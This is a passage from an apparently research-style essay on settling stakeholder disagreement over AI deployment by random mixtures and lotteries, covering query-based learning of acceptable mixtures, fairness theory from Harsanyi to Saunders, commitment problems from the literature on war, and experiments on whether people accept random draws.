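However, the proof relies on there being many versions to choose from, and developers usually have only a few. The best mixture can always be found at a point where boundaries cross each other or the edges of the set of possible mixtures. With three versions and 500 stakeholders, there are about 126,000 such points, which a computer can easily check. So I don't expect the hardness result to matter much when there are only a few versions, but the effort of asking people will.

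### Choosing at random whom to ask

With many stakeholders, the developer can draw a sample, learn the boundaries of the people in it, and adopt the mixture that the fewest of them reject. Teh and Goldberg prove that, with $k$ people drawn and probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of rejections in the whole population exceeds the minimum by at most

$$8n\sqrt{\frac{m\log(2ek/m)+\log(8/\delta)}{k}},$$

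where $e$ is about 2.718. As a share of $n$, this error depends on the size of the sample and not on the size of the population, so a sample of the same size serves a firm with a thousand customers and a firm with a million equally well. The guarantee itself is very loose. With three versions, keeping the error below 10% of the population with 95% confidence would take a sample of about 285,000.

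Simulations suggest that far smaller samples work. Teh and Goldberg generated populations of 500 simulated stakeholders with three options, and planted a mixture that 85% of them accepted. On average, optimising for a random sample of 120 left fewer than ten more stakeholders unsatisfied than the true optimum did, while a sample of 30 left about 30 more. The simulation assumed that the sampled stakeholders' boundaries were already known. With three options and a step of 1/32, learning 120 boundaries would take about 3,000 answers, each of which could require an evaluation run or a human review.

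Random selection matters because a method without it can't guarantee anything for the people it leaves out. Suppose the developer always consults the same $K$ of $n$ stakeholders, who all accept any mixture of options 1 and 2 and object only to option 3. The other $n-K$ might accept only option 2 if the developer picks option 1, and only option 1 if the developer picks anything else. They would then all reject the result, although one option would have suited everybody. Asking the same $K$ people more questions doesn't help, because they are indifferent between options 1 and 2.

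This worst case is contrived. When Teh and Goldberg consulted 100 of the 500 stakeholders at random, the average loss was about eight stakeholders, compared with 400 in the worst case. But a milder version could easily occur. A developer's internal teams and largest customers might all work in English and be indifferent between two safeguards, one of which refuses many harmless requests in Swahili. A random draw from all users would probably include some of the people affected, but it would still miss anyone who isn't a user, such as patients at a hospital that attackers could break into with the system's help.

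This draw selects the people to consult, so it is closer to sortition than to a lottery over policies. A developer could select people this way and still deploy a single version to everyone.

### Measuring how badly a mixture fails someone

A count of rejections also doesn't show how large each failure is. The hospital rejects the last two mixtures in the table, but one exceeds its limit by 1.75 percentage points and the other by 3. In *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) instead try to make the failures as small as possible.

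Yes-or-no answers don't reveal a shortfall in points, because doubling all of a stakeholder's scores along with the threshold would double the shortfall and leave every answer the same. Teh and Goldberg therefore measure the distance from a mixture to the stakeholder's boundary. With two versions, this distance is proportional to the share of traffic the developer would have to move to satisfy that stakeholder. They combine the distances $v_i$ into

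$$V_p = \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the average, and larger values of $p$ give more weight to the worst failures. In one simulation, counting only the worst failure instead of using the average cut the largest distance from 0.391 to 0.225 but raised the average distance from 0.047 to 0.066.

For the chatbot, any $p$ above 1 selects the halfway mixture, which sends 78.75% of conversations to the strict version. More stakeholders reject this mixture than any of the other three in the table. It also produces harmful replies 0.37% of the time, which is above the regulator's cap. Teh and Goldberg warn that requirements without exceptions should restrict which mixtures are allowed, rather than be terms in the sum. If the regulator's cap allows no exceptions, the developer must send at least 87.5% of conversations to the strict version, and the hospital's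 shortfall is smallest at exactly 87.5%.

The distance is also a questionable measure of harm. At the halfway mixture, the regulator and the hospital are equally far from their boundaries, with 0.07 percentage points too many harmful replies for the regulator and 0.875 points too many refusals for the hospital. Nothing in their answers shows that these excesses are equally serious. The formula allows different weights for different stakeholders, but someone has to choose them.

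Sometimes the answers don't determine the distance. A person who accepts only a guarantee of withholding will reject every mixture that gives open or staged release any chance, so their answers about mixtures can't show whether they object more to open release than to staged release. Teh and Goldberg assume the largest distance that fits the answers. They prove that if such people form a sizeable share of the population, no method can rule out a substantial loss, even with unlimited questions. People who fear a catastrophe may well answer this way, so the method could provide the least information about the stakeholders with the gravest objections.

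A developer who can ask only a limited number of questions has to decide how many people to spread them across. In a simulation with 1,000 stakeholders, ten options and 3,200 questions, asking 80 people 40 questions each worked best in a population with conflicting groups. Consulting only five people gave a result about six times as far above the optimum, even though the software learned their boundaries exactly. Asking 320 people ten questions each did about as badly as consulting five, because ten questions cover only the pure options.

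### What the averages leave out

The formulas for the chatbot are exact if the software chooses a version anew for each conversation. They are less useful for predicting what a particular customer gets if the developer assigns each customer to one version permanently, as companies often do in experiments. The hospital would then see a refusal rate of either 12% or 2%, whatever the average across customers. Some customers may also object to being part of an experiment.

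A one-off draw with the same probabilities breaks one of the original limits every time. The strict version's 12% refusal rate exceeds the hospital's limit, and the lenient version's 1% rate of harmful replies exceeds the safety team's. The model can still apply to a one-off draw when a stakeholder's standard is about chances, such as "at most a 10% chance of the unsafe option". An organiser has to tell stakeholders whether they are approving a routing mixture or a one-off draw, because approving the mixture is no evidence that they would accept the draw.

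Even with routing, the actual rate varies around the average. If there are 10,000 risky prompts in a month and each reply is independent, the two-thirds mixture produces about 47 harmful replies, give or take seven. The count would exceed the safety team's limit of 50 in nearly three months out of ten. With a million prompts a month, the rate would almost never exceed the limit. A small customer that checks its own logs could therefore reject a mixture that meets the limit on average.

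Averages are least suitable for rare disasters. A rate of harmful replies counts an insult the same as working instructions for a weapon. A stakeholder could score the instructions much lower, but if they were unlikely enough, the average would still be above the threshold. A stakeholder who wants a firm limit on the worst outcome needs a different rule, such as excluding any version that could produce it from the lottery.

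The results also assume that stakeholders answer accurately. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the software can repeat every question and use the majority answer. Teh and Goldberg's rule calls for 25 repetitions of each of the 109 questions, or 2,725 answers, to learn one boundary with 95% confidence in the ten-option case. An automated test could answer that many questions, but a compliance officer couldn't, and would probably make the same mistake each time a question was repeated.

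Deliberate misreporting is a bigger problem, and Choo and colleagues intentionally leave it out. In the original example, the hospital could falsely reject every mixture above 63% strict. The developer would then have to settle between 62.5% and 63%, which would keep refusals at or below 8.3% when they might otherwise reach 9%. The safety team has the same incentive to misreport. If the hospital pretends that its limit is 8.5% and the safety team pretends that its limit is 0.45%, the software will certify that no acceptable mixture exists, even though a range of them does. Publishing the tests and pass marks before the questioning starts would make such bluffs harder, but this isn't possible when a customer's test data are private.

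The developer can also influence the result by choosing the order in which the options are listed. When every stakeholder accepts several mixtures, the methods of Choo and colleagues choose the one that gives the first option on the list as much probability as possible. If the lenient version is listed first, 62.5% of conversations go to the strict version and 0.5% of replies are harmful. If the strict version is listed first, those figures are 70% and 0.44%. The stakeholders could agree beforehand to choose among the acceptable mixtures with a bargaining rule such as the Nash lottery, but they would then have to supply the scores that the yes-or-no method was meant to avoid.

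## Fair chances and fair results

When no option satisfies everyone, somebody has to lose. A lottery gives each side a chance of winning, and many people feel that this makes the loss fairer. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether it does.

### Ann, Bob and the coin

Utilitarians judge a situation by adding up everyone's wellbeing. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, earlier utilitarians took the adding for granted, and it was the economist John Harsanyi who supplied an argument for it. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, combined two requirements. Someone who compares risky plans for a whole society should rank them by expected utility, and should prefer any plan that gives everybody a higher expected utility. An evaluator who meets both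 requirements has to rank plans by a weighted sum,

$$W = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + \dots + a_nU_n,$$

where $U_i$ is the expected utility of person $i$ and $a_i$ is a fixed weight. If the evaluator counts everyone equally, only the total matters, however unevenly people share it.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected with a two-person case. Suppose Ann and Bob have equally strong claims to a single early-access place on a new system, and the place is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The developer can give it to Ann or toss a coin to choose between them. The last row of the table adds a plan with two places, where the coin decides whether both get in or neither does.

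| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the place to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin for it | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | 1 |
| Admit both or neither | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | 1 |

Harsanyi's formula rates all three plans equally. Diamond thought the coin toss better than simply choosing Ann, because it gives Bob a chance. His judgement concerns ex ante fairness, or fairness in people's chances. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, compares all three plans and adds the philosopher John Broome's point that the last plan seems better still, because it gives Ann and Bob the same chances as the toss and never leaves one of them behind the other. This point concerns ex post fairness, or fairness in what people end up with.

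Diamond's view conflicts with the independence axiom, a basic assumption of expected utility. In a simple form, the axiom requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as one between B and C. Giving the place to Bob is exactly as good as giving it to Ann, so by the axiom a toss between Ann and Bob is exactly as good as a toss that Ann wins either way. Anyone who thinks the toss between Ann and Bob is better has to reject the axiom or describe the outcomes differently.

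Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that even a weak concern for fair chances causes this conflict. Suppose someone prefers $8 for themselves and $5 for another person to $7 each. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the two receive the option this person chose or an outcome that pays the chooser $1,000 and the other person nothing. The chooser might now prefer $7 each, to make up for the other person's bad prospects. This switch seems reasonable, but it violates the axiom. Fudenberg and Levine find that five leading economic models of fairness can't account for it if they are extended to lotteries by expected utility. A model that uses each person's expected income instead can account for fair chances, but it ranks the coin toss the same as the plan that admits both or neither. They add that fairly simple variants can reflect a concern for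 both fair chances and fair results.

Broome keeps the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. Losing after a fair toss may be less bad for Bob than losing because nobody considered him. If fair treatment is worth 0.1 to the loser, the toss has a total of 1.1 and is better by Harsanyi's formula. However, as Fleurbaey points out, the axiom then rules out much less, since an outcome can include the history that led to it. An organiser would also have to decide how much a fair chance is worth. A value of 0.1 would justify a draw between options that are about equally good, but not one that might pick a much worse option.

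### The case for judging results

Fleurbaey argues that an impartial evaluator should look only at outcomes. If a device picks the winner and has the winner's name written on it, the evaluator doesn't mind whether the name is Ann or Bob, so making the name unreadable can't improve the device. A coin is much the same, because the way it leaves the hand already settles who will win. Whichever method the developer uses, one person will get the place and the other won't.

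This assumes that the choice was impartial in the first place. Fleurbaey accepts that the toss is better if Ann would otherwise get the place because she is the niece of the king's butler. People who distrust a developer may have no way other than a lottery to know that it isn't doing someone a favour. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, distinguishes fair outcomes from fair treatment, which depends on the intentions of whoever hands out the good. *The Luck of the Draw*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Stone's book of that name, explains that a lottery keeps both bad and good reasons out of a decision, so it is appropriate only when keeping out the bad ones matters more. A draw for early access could stop a developer from favouring its largest customer. A draw over release policies would also prevent safety evidence from affecting the choice, except where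 the organisers had already used that evidence to select the options.

Judging only by chances can also lead to strange conclusions. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) describes a climate change that will either benefit the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Either way, wellbeing will be distributed much worse than before. But if nobody's expected utility falls, the change counts as harmless under a rule based only on individual chances. A draw between open release and withholding could have the same fault. If staged release would be better than either, everyone knows in advance that the draw will produce a worse result than staged release, however even the chances are.

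It is also unclear when to stop tossing. Once Ann has won, a second toss would give Bob another chance, so it might seem fairer than keeping the result. The economists Epstein and Segal replied in 1992 that a decision can take account of the past, so one toss is enough. Losers may not agree, and experiments suggest that some people who accept a lottery beforehand want to reverse the result afterwards.

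Fleurbaey's own method finds, for each possible result, the equal level of wellbeing for everyone that would be just as good. It then averages those levels, weighted by probability. Someone who dislikes inequality might think that 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob is only as good as 0.3 each. Choosing Ann and tossing the coin then both score 0.3, while an even chance of admitting both or neither scores 0.5. The method requires numbers that are comparable between people, which the scores in the running example are not. But it gives an organiser a sensible reason to look for options with more even results before arranging a draw between uneven ones.

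### Efficiency before and after a draw

A draw can also waste value in a way that nobody would notice from its result. Ex post efficiency, which random ballot satisfies, concerns only the options a draw might pick. A lottery is ex ante efficient if no other lottery would give some people better chances without giving anyone worse ones. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, illustrate the difference with three people and six options:

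| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | X | B | Y | C | Z |
| Person 2 | B | Z | C | X | A | Y |
| Person 3 | C | Y | A | Z | B | X |

Majority votes among A, B and C form a cycle, and so do votes among X, Y and Z. For any two of the six options, at least one person prefers the first and at least one prefers the second. An equal draw among X, Y and Z is therefore ex post efficient, because replacing the winner with any other option would make someone worse off. But this draw gives each person an equal chance of their second, fourth or sixth choice. An equal draw among A, B and C would give each person an equal chance of their first, third or fifth choice, so all three people would prefer it.

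Adjusting the odds doesn't solve the problem. Echenique and colleagues explain that ex ante efficiency depends only on which options have a chance of winning, so any lottery that gives X, Y and Z each a chance is inefficient here.

A coin toss between two reasonable proposals can fail in the same way. In another of the paper's examples, five people each approve or disapprove of four options. Tossing a coin between two of the options gives four people a 50% chance of a result they approve and the fifth person no chance. Tossing between the other two gives all five a 50% chance. Mediation software should therefore compare whole lotteries as well as remove bad options.

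### Lottery voting

Amar (1984) proposed electing representatives by random ballot and called the method lottery voting. In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) extended the idea to group decisions and defended it as fair, which is a separate reason to favor it from the honest voting it encourages.

Saunders imagines a society where three quarters of the people always want the cheapest policy and one quarter would pay more for beauty and a clean environment. If they face four such decisions, the larger group wins all four under majority rule. Coin tosses would give each group two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Lottery voting gives the smaller group one on average, and gives every ballot the same chance of deciding the outcome. Under majority rule, the votes of a permanent minority never decide the outcome. Luxembourg was in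 a similar position in the European Economic Community of 1958, where weighted voting left it with no power.

The smaller group still has about a 32% chance of losing all four draws. Saunders accepts this because the group would go into the fifth vote with a real chance of winning, whereas under majority rule it would know it was going to lose.

Supporters of majority rule can reply that larger groups have a claim to win. If 65 stakeholders want open release and 35 want to withhold the system, a majority vote satisfies 65 people, while lottery voting satisfies 54.5 on average. Saunders answers with an example in which eight people split five to three on each of eight decisions. Under majority rule, people get their way 40 times in total, but it is always the same five people. Giving the larger group five decisions and the smaller group three lowers the total to 34, but everyone gets their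 way on some decisions. This is a good reply when there are many similar decisions, but a weak one for a single release.

A majority's claim need not rest on fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, discusses a rescuer who can save either five people or one. Broome thinks that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs fairness. This argument doesn't always favour the larger group in a deployment decision. If 35 people face a serious danger and 65 would gain some convenience, protecting the 35 may well do more good. Lottery voting can give extra ballots to people with more at stake, but this improves their odds without guaranteeing that they win.

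Another objection is that a draw ignores reasons. Suppose opinion starts out evenly divided and a debate moves it to 75% against 25%. The more persuasive side can still lose the draw. Saunders replies that majority rule doesn't reliably reward persuasion either. If a debate shifts opinion from 90–10 to 60–40, the minority has been far more persuasive but still loses the vote. Under lottery voting, every person it convinces improves its chances. People would therefore still have a reason to debate, but the losers would get no reason for the particular result. If a hospital asked why a dangerous system had been released to the public, the answer would be that someone else's ballot was drawn.

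Lottery voting may also encourage people to hold out for extreme options instead of compromising. Saunders suggests letting courts strike out policies that violate rights, and requiring an option to get perhaps 10% of the vote before it has any chance of being chosen. Saunders doesn't discuss how this threshold would bring back the tactical voting that random ballot avoids. If only 8 of 100 stakeholders support an option that needs 10 votes, they would do better to vote for their second choice.

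Separate draws can also produce combinations that nobody wanted, such as an open release with monitoring designed for a small trial. Saunders proposes voting on closely linked questions as a package. When questions are less closely linked, the organisers can announce one result before people vote on the next.

Saunders recommends lottery voting only when there is a persistent minority, interests conflict, and no option is terrible. If majorities change from issue to issue, Saunders thinks majority rule may well be better. Low stakes and high trust also make lottery voting more suitable, as when friends choose a restaurant. A developer's stakeholders could easily include a persistent minority, for example if the same safety groups lost every vote to the same customers. Major releases are much less likely to meet the other conditions.

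### From a scarce good to a shared policy

Ann and Bob each want a place that only one of them can have, whereas a release policy applies to everybody, including people who had no vote. Saunders nevertheless considers the two kinds of case similar, because in both only one of two groups can get its way. Saunders argues that a lottery may even be easier to justify in politics than in a rescue, because in politics it is often unclear whether either option is better overall. For example, if society can divide five units of wellbeing between two equal groups as 3 and 2 or as 2 and 3, each group can reasonably prefer the division that gives it more.

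Diamond's argument applies directly when two hospitals have equal claims to one early-access place. It also applies fairly well to deciding which of two equally suitable regions gets a system first. It is weaker when one option would do more good overall, because a draw might pick the worse one.

Stakeholders' reasons for their preferences also matter. A hospital that misses out on a place at least had a chance of something it wanted for itself. But a stakeholder who opposes open release because it could help criminals attack strangers wants those strangers to be safe. A 35% chance of withholding the model doesn't give that stakeholder a share of anything they were owed, and for the strangers it is a poor substitute for safety.

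Saunders's argument about influence applies better here, since stakeholders can have an equal claim to a say in a policy whatever their motives. But it covers only people with a ballot. If a hospital's patients had neither a vote nor a representative, a fair draw among everyone else would not help justify the risk to them.

### Options that nobody can undo

Attitudes to catastrophe complicate the choice between fair chances and fair results. Fleurbaey discusses a puzzle from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, which a case with two people can illustrate. Every plan in the table results in one death on average.

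| Plan | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person dies for certain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each person has a separate 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Both live or both die | 50% | 0% | 50% |

People who want to spread risk evenly prefer separate risks to a certain death for one person. Many people also want to avoid catastrophes, so they prefer one certain death to a 50% chance of two. An evaluator who uses expected utility and considers only the number of deaths can't hold both views. Moving from the certain death (top row) to separate risks (middle row) lowers the probability of one death by 50 percentage points and raises the probabilities of no deaths and two deaths by 25 points each. Moving from separate risks to the 50% chance of two deaths (bottom row) changes the probabilities by the same amounts. If the first change is an improvement, so is the second, and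 the 50% chance of two deaths ranks best.

A draw that might release a dangerous system to everyone resembles the bottom row, because its worst result would harm many people at once. Fleurbaey suspects that avoiding catastrophe for its own sake appeals to people mainly because a disaster could threaten later generations, and he recommends counting those generations among the people affected. That matters for a model whose weights nobody can take back, because most of the people who live with the decision may have had no part in making it.

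An irreversible option also undermines the argument that everyone gets a turn. Saunders worries that losers would bring the same proposal back at once in the hope of better luck, and suggests protecting each result for a period that people choose in a separate vote at the same time. They would weigh the risk of being stuck with a policy they dislike against the protection they would want if they won. A protected period works for a staged release or a decision to withhold. But publishing the weights is permanent, so a single win for open release would end the draws, while a win for withholding would last only until the next one.

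The same problem affects Saunders's suggestion that a wise minority should sometimes win so that events can prove it right. A developer could learn a lot by trying a minority's preferred safeguards for a month. But if the minority wanted to publish the model's weights and was wrong, the developer would find out too late to take them back.

### When people disagree about danger

Saunders excludes purely factual disputes from the case for lottery voting, and deployment decisions involve many such disputes, such as whether a model can help someone break into a well-defended network. How much risk is acceptable, however, is not a question of fact.

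Whichever method is fairer, majority vote may be more accurate than random ballot on questions of fact. Condorcet's jury theorem proves this for cases where each voter is more likely than not to be right and voters make their mistakes independently. If 101 stakeholders each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, while random ballot will be right only 60% of the time. But stakeholders' mistakes are rarely fully independent, since they often rely on the same test results and can be misled together. Gathering more evidence would probably work better than either method.

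A draw can also hide a factual disagreement. Suppose a regulator thinks an open release has a 20% chance of leading to a serious attack, the developer thinks 1%, and both accept an overall risk of at most 5%. A draw that gives open release a 25% chance satisfies them both, because even by the regulator's estimate the risk is 25% of 20%, or 5%. If the draw selects open release, however, the regulator faces a 20% risk, four times the agreed limit. The draw hasn't made the system safer or brought the two estimates closer. Further testing might do both, which is a good reason to delay the decision if the tests are feasible.

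Harsanyi's formula doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because expected utility depends on whose probabilities are used. Fleurbaey has the evaluator use their own best estimate, which may take other people's beliefs into account. That works for a single evaluator, but stakeholders who distrust the developer are unlikely to accept it as the evaluator. They would first have to agree on whose estimate to use, or on a group of experts to produce one.

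### Why the losers would comply

A lottery settles a dispute only if the losers accept the result. Research on war is relevant because states often have nobody to enforce their agreements. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that rational states usually have some settlement that both prefer to a costly fight. In one example, two sides can split $100 or fight for all of it, at a cost of $20 each and with even odds of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

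Some prizes seem impossible to split, such as a throne that two princes want. Fearon notes that the parties could in principle take turns or draw lots, and mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But states often find such arrangements unworkable. A dispute over the Spanish throne helped bring on the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, and letting the rival princes take turns as king would have broken too many conventions to work domestically.

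Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible prizes don't really explain wars. Whatever odds each side would have in a fight, both would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the damage. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. With Fearon's numbers, a coin toss for the whole $100 is worth $50 to each side beforehand, compared with $30 for fighting. After the toss, the loser has nothing, and fighting is still worth $30 if the odds haven't changed, so the loser has a reason to ignore the result.

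Stakeholders in a deployment decision can fight by going to court, lobbying for a new law or leaking documents. Their estimates of success also affect whether they would accept a lottery instead. As Fearon shows, if both sides are sure they would win the $100, each expects $80 from a fight and no division can satisfy them both. No lottery could either, because each side would need at least an 80% chance of winning. A developer and a regulator that are each certain of winning in court may therefore refuse any lottery.

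Changes in power can have a similar effect. In one of Powell's models, fighting destroys part of the prize, and a side that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight early. If fighting destroys a fifth of the value and both sides are very patient, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the odds of winning is enough to make that side prefer an early fight. A regulator that expects a popular system to become politically impossible to withdraw might likewise go to court before the lottery is held.

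Powell compares a workable lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. Before the draw, stakeholders could sign a contract not to challenge the result in court, and they could also put down deposits. In the $100 example, a loser who would forfeit more than $30 by fighting is better off complying. But a small patients' group might not be able to afford a deposit, and a regulator generally can't promise to ignore its legal duties. The organisers should therefore leave out any option that a regulator might later have to prohibit.

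Some results also need more enforcement than others. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the losers can do little to reverse it, so that result needs little enforcement. If the draw favours withholding, the developer has to keep withholding the system while customers ask for it and competitors release theirs. A contract or deposit would need to bind the developer most tightly in that case, until the protected period ends.

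## Experiments and surveys on accepting a draw

An organiser needs fewer contracts and deposits if people accept the result of a draw willingly. Researchers have studied this mostly with cash prizes, vaccines and housing, and they have usually found that people prefer some other method. A person might dislike leaving a decision to chance, distrust whoever runs the draw, or expect to do better under another method. An organiser can deal with only some of these reasons.

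Researchers can't tell these reasons apart if they ask people only whether a lottery is fair. They can remove self-interest by asking people with nothing at stake, or measure it by comparing the winners and losers of a random draw. To isolate a dislike of chance, they need to compare the lottery with an equally unpredictable procedure that doesn't involve an open draw. To test for distrust, they need to keep the draw the same and change who runs it.

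### Fair chances that people later revise

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, removed self-interest by asking students to divide chances between strangers. In their experiments, 702 students at the University of California, San Diego, divided lottery tickets between pairs of poor Kenyan families, and the family with the winning ticket received a real $10 donation. A computer had already assigned ten of the 20 tickets in each lottery, and the student assigned the other ten. If the computer had given eight tickets to family A and two to family B, the student could equalize their chances by giving two to A and eight to B. Students most often chose to equalize the chances.

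In some rounds, if the winning ticket was one of the student's ten, the researchers then said so without revealing which one, and let the student change the allocation. Because the computer's tickets had now lost, the allocation that had given both families equal overall chances gave family B an 80% chance. In 44% of these cases, the student had first equalised the overall chances and now switched to five tickets each. In just 17%, the student started with equal overall chances and left the allocation unchanged, as if one fair draw were enough.

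Switching defeats the student's original aim of giving family A a 50% chance. Half the time, the winner is one of the computer's tickets, and family A has an 80% chance. The other half of the time, family A now has a 50% chance, so its overall chance is 65%.

The students cared about these choices. Before learning anything about the winner, 72 of them could raise the prize from $10 to $15 by giving all ten tickets to the family they had favoured less, and 47% refused. Experience didn't reduce the switching, and when asked for explanations, several students wrote that they had used the same reasoning both times. Many students who had to write their instructions in advance asked the researchers to make the switch for them. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people who switch follow a simple rule of giving equal chances to people they can't tell apart whenever a decision comes up.

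Another group of 72 students could give up the opportunity to revise. They gave it up 41% of the time, asked to keep it 30% of the time, and said they didn't care the rest of the time. The share of allocations they revised fell from 65% to 37%. But the students most likely to switch were also the keenest to keep the option, so a voluntary promise not to reopen a draw would tend to bind the people least likely to reopen it anyway.

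The experiment is weak evidence about whether the losers of a deployment draw would comply, because no participant had lost anything or overturned a finished draw. It is more relevant to draws with several steps, such as eliminating one option and then choosing between the others. Each pause between steps could give fair-minded observers a reason to reset the odds, so an organiser who wants the original odds to hold should draw the final result in one step.

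### Dislike of chance itself

Bouacida and Foucart (2025), in *Rituals of Reason*, come closest to isolating a dislike of chance. Participants in their experiments chose how to award a cash bonus to half of them, either by an open lottery or by another procedure that was equally hard to predict. The title comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who wrote that people prefer the rituals of reason to accepting its limits.

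The first experiment took place in 2021, with 1,324 people from an online marketplace for small jobs. The lottery paid participants according to the next day's numbers in a state lottery, which they could check for themselves. Each person compared it with one of three alternatives:

| Alternative | How it selected the winners | Share preferring it to the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | Five moves, fixed in advance and played against everyone else | 62% |
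| Paintings | Guesses about which paintings one of the researchers liked better | 60% |
| Time | An obscure algorithm applied to a five-digit code | 43% |

The contest, the lottery and the algorithm were all largely a matter of luck. Bouacida and Foucart asked participants whether they expected to win, and the answers did not correlate with the results. Most participants still preferred a contest to the lottery, and most preferred the lottery to the algorithm. This suggests that many of them wanted the result to appear to have a reason, and that fewer objected to randomness itself.

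Rewarding skill may not have been the game's main attraction. In a variation, participants chose their moves in rock, paper, scissors and then learned that the game would pay the people who did worst. They supported the game about as often as before, although some may have missed the rule. Participants also liked the lottery more when they had something to do in it. It received 50% of the votes when they chose their own bets and 39% when the researchers chose for them, even though every bet had the same chance of winning.

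In 2023, Bouacida and Foucart ran a second experiment with 577 people in the United States. Given a choice between each procedure and a lottery, 78% chose rock, paper, scissors and 56% chose the algorithm. Participants made decisions in both of those procedures but not in the lottery. Under the same arrangement in the first experiment, the shares were 74% and 46% respectively. The preference for a contest therefore seems reliable. It is less clear whether people would also choose an arbitrary procedure just to avoid an open draw, since the share choosing the algorithm was below 50% in the first experiment and above it in the second.

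Overconfidence could explain part of the preference, because 73% of those offered rock, paper, scissors expected to win it and only 56% expected to win the lottery. But overconfidence doesn't explain most of the preference, since 63% of people who expected to win the lottery and lose the game still chose the game. Distrust is also unlikely to explain it, because a state lottery was easier to check than any of the alternatives.

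An expert panel choosing between two safety plans of similar quality may be no more predictable than a draw. If these results apply here, stakeholders would still accept the panel's choice more readily, because the panel would at least consider evidence and give reasons. The organiser of a draw could try to narrow this gap by involving stakeholders, for example by letting each contribute a number that helps determine the result.

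### What people stand to gain or lose

An organiser also has to persuade people to adopt a random method before they know the result. Heitzig and colleagues tested whether people would choose such a method with 616 online participants, who voted in groups of five on how to divide points worth a cent each. They used plurality voting for eight rounds and then MaxParC for eight more. MaxParC lets voters support a compromise on condition that enough others do. Each participant then chose one of the two methods for the last two rounds.

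Heitzig and colleagues designed every round so that three of the five people would earn most from the same option and could outvote the other two. Some of the other options divided the points more evenly. Only 32% of participants chose MaxParC. They would have expected 45% if everyone had understood the game and cared only about their own earnings.

Participants were significantly more likely to choose plurality if their interests usually matched the majority's, or if they had earned more under it in the earlier rounds. Dislike of chance explains the choices less well, because participants who described themselves as more averse to risk were less likely to choose plurality, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People who found MaxParC hard to understand tended to avoid it, so difficulty seems to have played some part. More than 68% agreed that MaxParC was fair, about twice the share who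 chose it. Average earnings were nearly the same under both methods, at 35.5 points for MaxParC and 36.3 for plurality.

However, if everyone had acted in their own interest under MaxParC, the full compromise would have won without a random element. Participants therefore weren't choosing between chance and certainty, and the 32% who chose the method might have rejected a plain lottery. Simulated players also took part in about half of the rounds, and all participants learned plurality first, which most would have known already.

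The majority's attitude is a problem for any organiser who needs agreement on the method. In the running example, the 45 who favour open release would win an honest plurality vote, so they have the least reason to accept random ballot. A developer probably can't adopt it over their objections.

Self-interest can also change what people think of a draw after it has happened. Bueno, Nunes and Zucco (2024), in *Benefits by Luck*, studied a Brazilian programme that sells heavily subsidised new homes to poor families. In Rio de Janeiro, the city government chose among applicants by lot, using numbers from Brazil's federal lottery. Winners and losers should therefore have been alike before the draw, so any later difference in their opinions probably comes from the result.

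The researchers interviewed 2,914 applicants by telephone. In the two surveys, 45% and 39% of non-winners called a lottery a just way to select people. Among people who had entered lotteries in 2016, winners were 22 percentage points more likely than non-winners to call it just, even though no winner had yet received a home. For lotteries held in 2011, the gap was 5 points. The effect may fade with time, but the surveys covered different applicants, so comparing them can't establish this. The researchers couldn't find many of the applicants, though winners and non-winners were about equally hard to reach.

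Winning made people think better of the lottery but didn't change their view of the programme much. At least four in five applicants already thought the programme improved people's lives, whether or not they had won. The winners' approval could do little for the lottery's overall popularity, because by August 2017 Rio had selected only about 6% of the 712,885 people who had entered.

Scientists show a similar pattern. Bueno and colleagues cite a survey about the Health Research Council of New Zealand, which allocates some research grants by lottery. Support was 78% among winners and 44% among the others. Respondents were also more likely to accept a lottery for exploratory projects (63%) than for other kinds (40%).

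These results suggest asking people to approve a deployment draw before anyone knows the outcome, and not treating the winners' later satisfaction as evidence that the method was fair. They also suggest that even a draw people agreed to beforehand will lose some support afterwards. Under random ballot in the running example, the losers would outnumber the winners whichever option the draw picked.

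### Draws compared with judgements of need

Asking the general public about goods for other people removes most of the self-interest from their answers. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,380 people in 14 countries, conducted between November 2020 and May 2021. Respondents read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read that the clinic would draw 500 names from a container. The others read that an independent committee of physicians would study the nurses' medical histories and choose the 500 who would benefit most. Each person rated how appropriate the method was, from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings overall and in seven of the countries.

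| Country | Lottery | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 countries | 37 | 61 |
| Chile | 21 | 51 |
| France | 22 | 54 |
| Spain | 29 | 61 |
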